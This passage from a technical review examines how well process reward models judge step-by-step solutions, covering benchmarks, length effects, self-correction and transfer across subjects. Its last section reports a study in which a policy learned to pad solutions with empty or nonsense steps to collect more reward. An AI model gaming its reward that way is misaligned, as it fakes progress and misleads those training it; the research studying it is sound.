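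Suppose a policy has written two solutions to an olympiad problem. Solution A reaches the right answer through an invalid step, while solution B is sound until a slip in the last line makes its answer wrong. A PRM that misses the invalid step picks A and is marked correct. One that detects both mistakes gives A little advantage over B, so it will sometimes pick B and be marked wrong. On hard problems, a PRM can therefore look better because it misses invalid steps.

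Many PRMs fail to flag a wrong step when the final answer is right. ProcessBench contains 521 solutions with a right answer and at least one wrong step, and of the 11 PRMs that Zhang and colleagues tested on them, only their own two released models found the error more than half the time. The published averages weight the four parts of ProcessBench equally, although the GSM8K part has only seven such solutions. When every solution is weighted equally, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B found 66% of the errors, compared with the published 58.1%, and Skywork's 7B PRM found 17%, compared with the published 27.8%.

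Best-of-N barely measures how well a model judges individual steps. The clearest sign is a comparison between Qwen's 72B PRM and an ORM of the same size. Their best-of-8 accuracy was nearly equal, at 69.3% for the PRM and 68.9% for the ORM, but the PRM was much better at finding errors. On ProcessBench, where the ORM scored each partial solution in turn, the PRM's F1 was 78.3 and the ORM's was 38.9.

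Zhang and colleagues also suspect that tuning PRMs for best-of-N turns them into ORMs in practice. If a PRM's lowest score is usually on the final step, where the answer normally appears, then the minimum rule mostly rates the answer. They found the lowest score there in more than 40% of solutions for four open PRMs:

| PRM | Lowest score on the final step (% of solutions) |
| --- | --- |
| EurusPRM, stage 1 | 54.6 |
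| EurusPRM, stage 2 | 52.9 |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 44.5 |
| Skywork 7B | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 17.5 |
| Qwen maths model trained on Math-Shepherd data | 9.8 |

In a nine-step solution, the lowest score would fall on the final step 11% of the time by chance, so a rate of 40% or more is a real concentration. It is less clear that tuning for best-of-N caused it. Training data can't be the whole explanation either, because two of the PRMs in the table were trained on Math-Shepherd data and their rates are 44.5% and 9.8%. A low rate doesn't prove that a PRM judges steps well. The PRM with the 9.8% rate found only 3.8% of the errors in solutions that reached the right answer, by the published average.

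### How length causes false alarms

A PRM that judges single steps well can still judge long solutions badly. If it wrongly flags a correct step with probability $a$, and these mistakes are independent, the chance that it flags at least one step in a flawless solution of $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-a)^T$$

If a PRM flags 2% of correct steps ($a = 0.02$), it flags 18% of flawless ten-step solutions and 64% of flawless fifty-step ones. A reasoning model's chain of thought can have 150 steps if a developer splits it at blank lines, and at that length the PRM flags 95% of flawless solutions. To bring that down to 18%, it would have to flag only about one correct step in 740.

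A PRM's mistakes are correlated. Misinterpreting a problem may cause it to wrongly flag several steps of the same solution, so at a given error rate per step, fewer solutions contain a false alarm. The calculation therefore overstates the problem, but a longer solution still gives the PRM more chances to make a mistake.

Best-of-N has no threshold, so false alarms matter there only if they change the ranking, which they can under the product rule. Suppose a PRM gives 0.98 to every step of a flawless fifty-step solution. The product is 0.36. A ten-step solution with nine scores of 0.98 and one of 0.5 gets 0.42, so the shorter solution ranks higher despite its doubtful step. If 2% of steps scored 0.98 are in fact wrong, this ranking is reasonable, since a fifty-step solution has more steps that could be wrong. But if the PRM never scores a correct step above 0.98, the product penalises long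 solutions even when there is no sign of an error.

One remedy is the geometric mean, the $T$-th root of the product, which gives the fifty-step solution 0.98 and the ten-step one 0.92. *Grounding the Score* (2026) compared five rules for choosing among solutions to problems with images, and the geometric mean was best or nearly best throughout. But in a long solution, a fatal error in one step barely lowers the geometric mean. If one step of a fifty-step solution scores 0.19 and the rest score 1.00, the geometric mean is 0.97.

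### Error bounds that grow with length

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, turn the worry about length into a theorem. Let $u_t$ be the true probability that step $t$ is right given that the earlier steps are, and let $\hat{u}_t$ be the PRM's estimate of it. The true chance that the solution is right is the product of the $u_t$, and the PRM's verdict is the product of the $\hat{u}_t$. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the error in the logarithm of the verdict is

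$$\Delta = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\log \hat{u}_t - \log u_t\right)$$

They prove that its average square is at least proportional to the number of steps:

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta^2] \ge (\sigma^2 - 2\gamma)\,T$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the least variance that the random part of each step's error can have, and $\gamma$ limits how far the errors can cancel out. For an ORM, which makes one estimate for the whole solution, the corresponding error $\epsilon$ has an upper bound that does not involve $T$:

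$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon^2] \le \tau^2 + \beta^2$$

where $\tau^2$ limits the variance of the random part and $\beta^2$ is the average square of the systematic part.

If $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0$, each step's estimate is typically off by about 10%. The typical error in the product is, by the bound, at least a factor of 1.4 after ten steps and 2.0 after fifty.

The proof rests on several assumptions:

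- The PRM combines its scores by the product rule.
- If the final step is right, all the earlier steps are right.
- Every step's error has some randomness, and $\sigma^2$ is greater than $2\gamma$, so the errors mostly don't cancel.
- The variance of the ORM's error has a limit that does not depend on length.

Much of the difference between the two kinds of model comes from the last assumption, that the random part of the ORM's error stays within a fixed limit. The theorem doesn't prove this, and an ORM may well get worse on long solutions.

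The assumption about randomness is also odd for a discriminative PRM. A trained classifier always gives the same text the same score, so its error on a given solution has no variance. The bound must therefore average over something else, such as many PRMs trained on different samples of data.

More importantly, the bound doesn't apply to the experiments, in which Lee and colleagues scored each solution by its lowest step score. The proof adds up errors across steps, but taking the minimum doesn't. If every estimate is within 10% of the true value, the lowest estimate is within 10% of the lowest true value, however many steps there are. Length still matters because a long solution has more chances to receive one undeserved low score, but this is the false-alarm problem again and needs a different proof.

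Lee and colleagues report in a footnote to the later version of their paper that it made only a marginal difference whether they used the minimum, average, product or last of the step scores. This makes the theorem's explanation still less likely. If the accumulation of errors were the main problem, the last score should have done clearly better, because using it alone doesn't accumulate errors across the step scores.

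Lee and colleagues' measurements of how solution length affects verifiers are more useful than the theorem, but the results are mixed. As solutions got longer, both discriminative and generative PRMs became considerably worse than ORMs at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Across 14 subjects, the correlation between the average number of steps and the gain from using a verifier instead of majority voting was −0.61 for generative PRMs but practically zero (−0.06) for discriminative ones. It was 0.32 for discriminative ORMs and 0.40 for generative ORMs, though with 14 subjects even correlations of that size could easily be chance.

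### Solutions that correct themselves

When training PRMs, developers also often assume that a correct final step implies correct earlier steps, and either drop the steps after the first error or label them all as incorrect. This assumption fails when a policy notices its mistake and recovers, as reasoning models often do.

Suppose that after claiming there were 18 pink and 6 white flamingos, the policy had written, "Wait, painting six of them leaves only 12 pink," and gone on to the right answer, 24. Step 2 is still wrong. If it scores 0.19 again, the minimum and the product can be at most 0.19, whatever the later steps score. Perfect correctness labels would make this worse, because they would push the score for step 2 towards zero. The last score could reflect the recovery, but if a PRM is trained only on steps up to the first error, its training data contains no labeled corrections.

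To test this, Lee and colleagues used the ProcessBench solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer, which make up 15.3% of the benchmark. PRMs did particularly poorly at recognising these solutions as right. Going from a 1.5B to a 7B base model made the ORMs better at it and the PRMs worse. The ORMs' performance dropped significantly when Lee and colleagues replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions, so the ORMs weren't just recognising familiar answers.

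The result is less damaging to PRMs than it sounds. Lee and colleagues evidently used the same 521 solutions on which Zhang and colleagues tested error-finding, since both sets make up 15.3% of ProcessBench's 3,400 solutions and were selected by the same rule. Rejecting one of these solutions counts as a success in Zhang's test but as a failure in Lee's, so the larger PRMs may have done worse on Lee's test simply because they were better at finding errors. The selection rule also doesn't require the policy to have corrected its mistake. Some of the solutions may contain a correction, but others may reach the right answer by luck, and a verifier meant to check reasoning should reject those.

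In *Beyond the First Error*, Yang, He and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test. They collected two sets of solutions with correct answers, one without errors and one in which the policy made mistakes and then corrected them. The table shows how often three PRMs accepted the solutions.

| PRM | No errors | Errors, then corrections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 98% | 88% |
| Skywork 7B | 93% | 59% |
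| Math-Shepherd 7B | 79% | 27% |

Self-correction makes acceptance less likely. But a high acceptance rate is ambiguous, since a PRM might accept a corrected solution either because it recognised the correction or because it missed the mistake.

To remedy this, Yang and colleagues label every step, including those after an error. A step counts as wrong if it builds on an earlier mistake, and as right if it corrects the mistake or makes a fresh start without errors. Under these rules, the last two steps of the original flamingo solution are wrong, while the correction in the altered version is right. They used a reasoning model to apply the rules and produce 1.7 million training samples for a 7B PRM, which rates a solution by the score of its last step.

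When this PRM chose among 64 solutions per problem on MATH500, accuracy was 81.6%, compared with 77.8% for the next-best PRM. The team also compared the new labels with Monte Carlo labels by training a PRM on each, using the same solutions, which contained about a million steps. The PRM trained on the new labels scored 2.6 points higher on solutions from a Qwen policy and 8.2 points higher on solutions from a Llama policy. The Monte Carlo labels were based on continuations from a Qwen model, which may be why they transferred poorly to Llama. Producing them took about 23,000 GPU hours.

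On a test of single steps, the new PRM's F1 for recognising correct steps was 82.8, against 76.8 for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Qwen model accepted 97% of the correct steps, but only 63% of the steps it accepted were correct. This matches its high scores for the later flamingo steps, which build on a false total. A PRM trained on the Math-Shepherd data scored 75.8 by accepting almost everything, so on this test the Qwen model was hardly better than accepting every step. But the new PRM had an advantage, because the test solutions came from the same policy as its training data and the other PRMs had not been trained to judge steps after an error.

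### DeltaBench

Long chains of thought from reasoning models are the hardest case, and DeltaBench tests verifiers on them. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces the benchmark, which contains 1,236 chains by DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B-Preview and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking on problems in mathematics, programming, science and general reasoning. GPT-4 grouped each chain's paragraphs into sections, one per subtask. The average chain has about 16 sections and 4,400 tokens. Human annotators then marked every section for errors, usefulness and reflection (places where the model reconsiders its work).

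In 67.8% of the chains that contained reflection, none of the reflection helped to reach the right answer. (The paper's introduction gives this figure as a share of reflections, but the breakdown counts chains.) About 27% of the sections were redundant. A PRM therefore can't reliably treat a passage beginning with "wait" as a correction.

The task is to find every section that contains an error, not just the first. He et al. flagged a section if its score was more than one standard deviation below the PRM's average over the whole dataset. They also measured how often the lowest-scoring section in a chain contained an error.

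| PRM | F1 | Lowest-scoring section has an error (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 29.2 | 49.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 26.4 | 41.1 |
| RLHFlow, DeepSeek data | 12.0 | 12.6 |
| RLHFlow, Mistral data | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Skywork 1.5B | 3.1 | 31.9 |
| Skywork 7B | 2.2 | 31.6 |

The F1 scores are poor, and the larger Qwen model did worse than the smaller one, but this is partly due to the threshold. The Skywork models had very low F1 scores, but they gave their lowest score to a faulty section more than twice as often as the RLHFlow models did. They could therefore rank sections to some extent, but applying the threshold lost that information. Even for the best PRM, though, the lowest-scoring section had an error only about half the time.

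On DeltaBench, models that wrote out their criticism often did no better than classifiers. GPT-4-turbo had the best F1, 40.8, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 28.4 and o1-mini 19.9, both below the 7B Qwen classifier. Checking long chains is therefore hard for both kinds of model. DeltaBench dates from early 2025, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models would do as critics.

### PRMs for long reasoning

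Reasoning models usually produce a long, untidy chain of thought followed by a short, orderly write-up. Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonFlux-PRM*, argue that existing PRMs can score the write-up but not the thinking before it, because they were trained on text like the write-up. When Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 1,000 outputs each from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, its scores for the two models' thinking overlapped heavily, while its scores for their write-ups were further apart. This is only indirect evidence, since a difference between two models' scores doesn't show that the scores are right.

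In a more practical test, Zou and colleagues used PRMs to select training data. For each PRM, they took the 1,000 outputs with the highest average step score from a pool of 59,000 Gemini outputs and fine-tuned a 14B Qwen model on them.

| How the 1,000 examples were chosen | MATH500 accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Math-Shepherd 7B | 67.8 |
| At random | 68.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 77.0 |
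| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, reading only the write-up | 77.8 |
| By people | 78.8 |
| ReasonFlux-PRM-7B | 84.8 |

Letting the 72B PRM read only the write-up improved its results by less than a point, so the mismatch between thinking and write-up explains little of the model's shortfall here. ReasonFlux-PRM did much better with a tenth as many parameters.

Its training labels combine three scores for each step of the thinking: how similar the step's content is to the corresponding step of the write-up, how GPT-4o judges its quality, and how closely it follows from the previous step. None of these requires every step to be right. But if the write-up is wrong, the thinking that led to it will still score well on similarity. The score for following the previous step may also penalise a policy for dropping a bad idea and starting again, although the quality score can offset this.

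A further label rates the whole output. GPT-4o summarises the strategy, another model tries to solve the problem several times using that strategy, and the label is its success rate. The overall verdict is

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \hat{r}_t + \alpha\, \hat{r}_{\text{final}}$$

where $\hat{r}_t$ is the score for step $t$, $\hat{r}_{\text{final}}$ is the score for the whole output and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Averaging the steps means that one abandoned mistake can't sink a long solution, and the verdict doesn't automatically fall with length. The drawback is dilution: among fifty steps, changing one score from 1 to 0 lowers the average by only 0.02, whether or not the policy ever corrected the error. The score for the whole output has to catch fatal mistakes, and it seems to matter a good deal. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1.0 increased MATH500 accuracy from 81.2% to 84.8%,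 and the fine-tuned model went from one to five correct answers on a set of 15 AIME problems.

ReasonFlux-PRM also uses the finished write-up when it scores the thinking, so unlike a PRM that scores each step as it appears, it can account for how an idea turned out. But because it needs the write-up, these scores can't guide a search while the policy is still generating its thinking.

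## Performance on harder problems, other subjects and stronger models

Developers may use a PRM on harder problems than it was trained on, in new subjects, or with a stronger policy than those that wrote its training solutions. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how differently policies can solve the same problem. The task is to find the largest of five different numbers whose pairwise sums are 101 through 109 and 111. The answer is 57. GPT-4o analysed the sums and calculated, a 72B Qwen model set up equations, and a 1.5B Qwen model tried out numbers and got the answer wrong. If all of a PRM's training solutions came from one of these models, solutions from the other two would be in styles missing from its training data.

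### Harder problems

The table shows F1 scores on the four parts of ProcessBench, ordered from easiest to hardest. It covers five classifiers that Zhang and colleagues tested and two reasoning models that Feng and colleagues prompted to write out their checks.

| Verifier | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 87.3 | 80.6 | 74.3 | 71.1 | 16.2 |
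| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 82.4 | 77.6 | 67.5 | 66.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen 7B, PRM800K data | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 23.9 |
| Skywork 7B | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 49.8 |
| Qwen 7B, Math-Shepherd data | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 54.8 |
| QwQ-32B, written checks | 90.2 | 86.5 | 81.2 | 77.0 | 13.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, written checks | 89.3 | 86.5 | 82.1 | 76.0 | 13.3 |

The two released Qwen PRMs score about 16 points lower on the hardest part than on the easiest. The reasoning models lose 13 points, so most of this drop probably isn't caused by the classifier form. The 72B PRM scores 3 to 7 points higher than the 7B PRM on every part, but its score falls just as far.

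The two weakest PRMs on Omni-MATH fail in different ways. The one trained on Math-Shepherd data still passes about 95% of flawless solutions, but the share of errors it finds drops from 46.4% on GSM8K to 4.0% on Omni-MATH. Skywork's PRM also finds fewer errors (down from 61.8% to 14.0%), and it rejects far more flawless solutions, passing 82.9% of them on GSM8K but only 41.9% on Omni-MATH.

Difficulty seems to matter more than unfamiliarity. The PRM800K model was trained only on labels for MATH problems, yet it did better on GSM8K than on MATH, though its base model had probably already been trained on plenty of grade-school maths. Better data narrows the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which has the same base model but was trained on 1.5 million filtered samples, has a performance drop that is a third smaller.

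### Looking up similar problems

One remedy for unfamiliar problems is to show the PRM similar ones with their solutions. RetrievalPRM, the model that Zhu and colleagues built, turns every question into a vector using Sentence-BERT, a network that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. After compressing the vectors, it compares the target question's vector $e$ with each stored question's vector $e_i$ by the cosine of the angle between them:

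$$\text{similarity} = \frac{e \cdot e_i}{|e|\,|e_i|}$$

The most similar questions and their solutions go at the start of the prompt. A second search looks for steps that resemble the one the PRM is about to score, but only among solutions to similar questions, because the same notation can mean different things in different problems. For example, $p$ may be a prime number in one problem and a probability in another. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore references that don't help. The table shows F1 scores on ProcessBench.

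| References in the prompt | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.6 | 67.5 | 55.8 | 50.9 | 59.9 |
| Similar steps | 67.5 | 69.2 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 63.0 |
| Similar questions | 74.9 | 71.2 | 59.8 | 54.4 | 65.0 |
| Both | 74.6 | 71.1 | 60.2 | 57.3 | 65.8 |

Retrieval helps on every part, but the gap between GSM8K and Omni-MATH grows from 14.7 to 17.3 points. If unfamiliar questions were the main reason for low scores on Omni-MATH, retrieval should have helped most there, but it helped most on GSM8K. Zhu and colleagues' comparison also omits Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which scored 73.5 on average without retrieval. Retrieval also slows the classifier, because the references change from step to step and a single pass can no longer score the whole solution.

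### Olympiad proofs by frontier models

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) used both harder problems and stronger policies in *Hard2Verify*. They collected 80 problems from recent olympiads, had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions, and kept 200 of these. More than three-quarters of the solutions answer open-ended questions, so a verifier gains little from having memorized the final answer. Experts marked all 1,860 steps. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

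The table compares F1 scores for finding the first error on ProcessBench and on Hard2Verify.

| Verifier | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 73.5 | 32.5 |
| Universal-PRM 7B | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| Skywork 7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1, written checks | 83.5 | 45.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, written checks | 61.2 | 16.4 |

DeepSeek-R1 loses 38 points and the 72B classifier loses 41, so written checks alone don't prevent the drop. Stronger models do better. GPT-5 scored 69.7, and gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 60.6.

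Pandit and colleagues describe the PRMs as performing well below random guessing, which they set at 50. That baseline is too high for the task of finding the first wrong step, because a random guesser wouldn't name the exact step half the time. It is right for their other main task, which asks for a yes-or-no verdict on every step. On that task, Universal-PRM scored 60.3, Qwen's 7B model 42.4 and its 72B model 35.5. The 72B model's average accuracy over right and wrong steps was 55.8%. Given that average and its score, its accuracy must have been about 90% on one kind of step and 22% on the other. Presumably it accepted most of the right steps and missed most of the wrong ones.

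Some of this comes from how Hard2Verify defines an error. It counts every step that builds on an earlier mistake as wrong, whereas Qwen's PRMs weren't trained on steps after the first error. That difference can't affect the search for the first error. Hard2Verify also counts a step as wrong if the policy hasn't justified it sufficiently. This can affect the search, because most training labels follow a looser standard. A classifier could learn the stricter standard from new labels.

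It is less clear that they could teach it to find what a proof leaves out. In one solution, Claude Sonnet 4 split a proof into cases and handled only one. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B, which writes out its checks, approved the step. Longer reasoning seems to help. The F1 of gpt-oss-20B on single steps rose from 59.7 at its lowest reasoning effort to 70.9 at its highest, while a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks made almost no difference. Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking a proof is sequential work. A classifier's fixed number of layers limits how much of that work it can do.

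### Other subjects

*VersaPRM* tests maths PRMs on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. An 8B Llama model wrote 16 solutions per question, and each solution's vote was weighted by its lowest step score. The table shows the percentage-point gain over ordinary majority voting for Math-Shepherd's PRM and for a Qwen PRM trained on PRM800K.

| Subject | Majority voting (%) | Math-Shepherd | Qwen, PRM800K |
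| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Biology | 75.4 | 0.0 | +0.3 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |

Each subject has at most 150 questions, so a one-point gain means one or two more correct answers. The PRMs clearly help in mathematics and the subjects that use it, but hardly at all in others.

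The proposed remedy is to train on every subject. VersaPRM is a Llama-based PRM, already trained on PRM800K, that was trained further on 84,098 solutions to 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. In law, it improved on majority voting by 7.9%, compared with 1.3% for the Qwen PRM. The test questions were new but came from the same 14 subjects as the training questions, so this shows that data from a subject helps in that subject. It doesn't show that the PRM would work in a subject it wasn't trained on.

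Training on a variety of subjects also helped. The team trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of the data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on the mixed sample did better in the other subjects and slightly better in mathematics, so it hadn't just learned the format of MMLU-Pro questions. Using a Qwen maths model as the base gave worse results, which the team attributes to that model's limited general knowledge.

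Programming is closer to mathematics. In *From Mathematical Reasoning to Code* (AAAI 2026), Chen, Wang and colleagues trained one 72B PRM on mathematics and another on code, and used them to choose among programs. The table shows their results averaged over four programming benchmarks.

| Policy | One program | Majority voting | Maths PRM | Code PRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 54.1 | 55.4 | 60.0 | 58.5 |
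| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 60.8 | 62.8 | 65.2 | 64.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 61.5 | 64.4 | 65.5 | 65.2 |

The maths PRM did slightly better than the code PRM with every policy. This is good evidence that step scoring transfers from mathematics to code, but it doesn't show that code data is unnecessary. The maths data included PRM800K's human labels, while language models labelled all the code data, so a code PRM with equally good labels might have beaten the maths PRM. Chen and colleagues also found that the solutions the two PRMs picked produced more similar activity inside a reference model than unselected solutions did. They take this as a sign that PRMs recognise reasoning patterns common to both subjects, such as rethinking an earlier step, but the PRMs could equally be favouring a style of writing.

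### Four kinds of verifier in fourteen subjects

Lee and colleagues asked whether PRMs are the right choice outside mathematics. They trained discriminative and generative versions of PRMs and ORMs from the same base models, using PRM800K for mathematics and VersaPRM's data for the 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro. They trained the generative verifiers on checks by QwQ-32B, after removing those that disagreed with the labels.

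In mathematics, the discriminative PRM beat the discriminative ORM, and the generative verifiers generally did better than both. When choosing among solutions across the 14 subjects, the discriminative PRM only matched the discriminative ORM, the generative PRM did worse than both, and the generative ORM did best. The pattern held for solutions from four other models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, although the verifiers were trained only on solutions from one 8B model.

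The source of the labels changed along with the subjects, since people labelled PRM800K but a 70B Llama model labelled the steps in VersaPRM's data. When the VersaPRM team checked 90 of the labelled solutions by hand, they agreed with 83% of the "no errors" verdicts and 70% of the others. They estimate that about three-quarters of the whole set has correct labels. The ORMs avoided this problem because their labels come from the answer key. So the PRM may have lost its advantage because its labels were worse, rather than because step scoring works less well in law or history.

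One of Lee and colleagues' training examples shows how a faulty step can go uncaught. The question is whether a shopper who said nothing when she saw a display case about to fall on a stranger had a legal duty to act. The solution correctly answers no, but one step claims that Good Samaritan laws protect people who fail to help, when they generally protect people who do help. In its check, QwQ-32B describes the law correctly but still approves the solution. The example is good training data for an ORM because the final answer is right, but training a PRM on it would require someone to notice the faulty step.

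To test the effect of bad labels, Lee and colleagues randomly flipped some of PRM800K's step labels, varying the share of solutions affected and the chance of a flip at each step. They then measured how well 1.5B verifiers told right GSM8K solutions from wrong ones. The discriminative PRM was highly sensitive to the noise, and the generative PRM was much more robust. (The paper's introduction says the discriminative ORM was the sensitive model, but its account of the experiment says it was the PRM.) Lee and colleagues suggest that random noise can act as mild regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its data too closely. The filter may be a simpler explanation. If it ran after the labels were flipped, it would have removed most of the flipped ones, because they would seldom match QwQ-32B's checks. Random flips are also less harmful than a judge's real mistakes, which probably recur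 on the same kinds of step and so teach the classifier a consistent error.

In another experiment, each verifier was trained and tested on a single subject. Both discriminative models did much worse than when trained on all 14 subjects, with a slightly larger drop for the ORM. The generative models did only slightly worse, and in some cases they improved. Training on one subject reduces the amount of data as well as its variety. History, for example, has only 1,275 of the 84,098 training solutions. The equal-sized comparison in *VersaPRM* is therefore better evidence that variety matters.

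A more specific reason for the generative PRM's failure is that its training data contains few long solutions. The filter keeps a check only if its verdicts match the labels on every step up to the first error. If verdicts and labels agree on 95% of steps, independently, the filter keeps 77% of five-step checks but only 36% of twenty-step checks. The ORM's filter compares one verdict per solution, so it favors short solutions much less.

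Lee and colleagues measured the mismatch between solution lengths in training and test with the Wasserstein distance, which is zero for identical distributions and grows with how far one must shift to match the other. The distance was 0.20 for the unfiltered data, 0.53 for the generative ORM's data and 3.08 for the generative PRM's. Across subjects, it ranged from 0.58 in history to 12.7 in engineering. Subjects with a larger mismatch tended to gain less from the generative PRM (correlation −0.63), but the correlation was weak for the other three verifiers. The filter also left the generative PRM with 94,156 examples, compared with 171,780 for the ORM. Both problems come from the implementation, and a developer could reduce them by collecting more checks of long solutions.

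### Stronger policies

A PRM may add little when the policy is already good. Feng and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B choose among solutions by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, scoring each solution by its lowest step score. The problems came from AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and CNMO 2024, a Chinese olympiad. The table converts their percentages into the number of problems solved, out of 78. The fifth column gives the results when each policy judged its own solutions, and the last counts the problems with at least one right solution.

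| Policy | Solutions per problem | Majority voting | 72B PRM | Own judgement | Any right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 16 | 63 | 62 | 66 | 68 |
| QwQ-32B | 64 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 73 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16 | 63 | 62 | 64 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64 | 64 | 64 | 66 | 72 |

Over both policies, three contests and four values of N, the PRM beat majority voting in 2 of the 24 comparisons, lost in 5 and tied in 17, and each win or loss was by one problem. The PRM was therefore about as good as voting and added nothing to it. Feng and colleagues write that PRMs often do worse than majority voting with such policies, which is too strong a claim for these results. The policies' own judgements were better by only two or three problems in most rows.

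Better selection could have improved the results, since QwQ-32B's 64 solutions included a right one for nine problems that both voting and the PRM got wrong. But these are the hardest problems to select on, because right solutions are rare. Suppose only one of the 64 is right, and the PRM scores a right solution above a wrong one 90% of the time. If the scores of right and wrong solutions follow normal distributions of equal width, the right one ranks first only about 30% of the time. The lowest-score rule may have made selection worse if the PRM was given the policies' long reasoning, because it then had many chances to give a correct step a low score by mistake.

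The programming results follow a similar pattern. The maths PRM's lead over majority voting fell from 4.7 points with the 7B policy to 1.1 with QwQ-32B-Preview. With 16 solutions per question, VersaPRM still gave a small improvement over voting on DeepSeek-R1's answers to law questions, so a PRM trained on data from the subject can help even when the policy is strong.

None of these experiments shows whether strong policies make mistakes that are harder to detect. Hard2Verify gives some evidence, because its three policies worked on the same pool of problems. As verifiers, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all caught errors by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest policy, more easily than the other two policies' errors. GPT-5 and Gemini had the most trouble with Gemini's errors. Pandit and colleagues didn't break down the PRMs' results by policy, and newer models have overtaken all three policies.

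Each model judged a larger share of its own steps correctly than it had written correctly. This has been taken as a reason for optimism that a verifier needn't be as strong as the policy, but it is weak evidence. If 60% of a solution's steps are right, a verifier that approves every step is also right 60% of the time.

When the policy changes, the obvious remedy is to train the PRM on the new policy's solutions. PRIME does this during reinforcement learning, but only where a program can check the answers. Step labels are harder to get. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work, about 16 minutes per step including the reviews, so a language model would probably have to supply most of the labels, and some of them would be wrong.

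## Reward hacking that comes from adding up step rewards

Reinforcement learning usually adds up the step scores to get the reward, so the policy gets a higher reward for writing more steps even if every score is accurate.

### From step scores to a training signal

The training algorithm treats the score for step $t$ as a reward $r_t$ that arrives at the end of the step. It then credits the step with its return, the sum of the rewards from there to the end of the solution:

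$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{n} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, r_i$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. The algorithm computes the step's advantage by subtracting a baseline, often an average over other solutions to the same problem, from the return. Training makes steps with a positive advantage more likely and steps with a negative one less likely.

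Suppose a PRM gives 0.9 to every step of two correct solutions. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 1$, a ten-step solution gets a total reward of 9.0 and a three-step one gets 2.7, though the steps are equally good. If each solution serves as the other's baseline, the long one has an advantage of +6.3 and the short one −6.3. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 narrows the gap, but the long solution still gets 5.9 and the short one 2.4.

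Summing also lets a few high-scoring steps make up for a wrong one, as Pan and colleagues point out. If one of the ten steps scores 0.1 instead of 0.9, the long solution still earns 8.2.

### Policies that learn to pad

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (October 2024), Gao, Xu and colleagues documented reward hacking caused by summing step rewards. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with PPO. A right answer added 5 to the reward, and each step added its PRM score, which was at most 1. Six needless steps scoring 0.9 each therefore added 5.4, more than a right answer did.

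The policy's solutions grew longer, with more and more steps, many of them short and useless. Eventually some steps were a single word or an emoji. In one example, the task is to find the tenth term of a sequence. The solution begins with "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Find known numbers" (0.97), does no mathematics, and ends with steps such as "nothing" (0.13). Its return was 146.42, which takes more than 140 steps.

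The PRM scored the empty opening steps close to 1, which fits Gao and colleagues' conclusion that it can't recognise meaningless repetition as poor. But it gave the nonsense at the end very low scores. The policy still gained reward from that nonsense, because even 0.13 is more than the zero it would get for stopping.

They also tested some common remedies on correct solutions altered by adding lines such as "Step done", repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. With enough repetition, all three kinds of altered solution still had a higher return than the original when each step carried a penalty. Dividing the rewards by the number of steps failed when the last sentence was repeated often enough.

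### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues propose two other remedies. Clip subtracts a threshold $\eta$ from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

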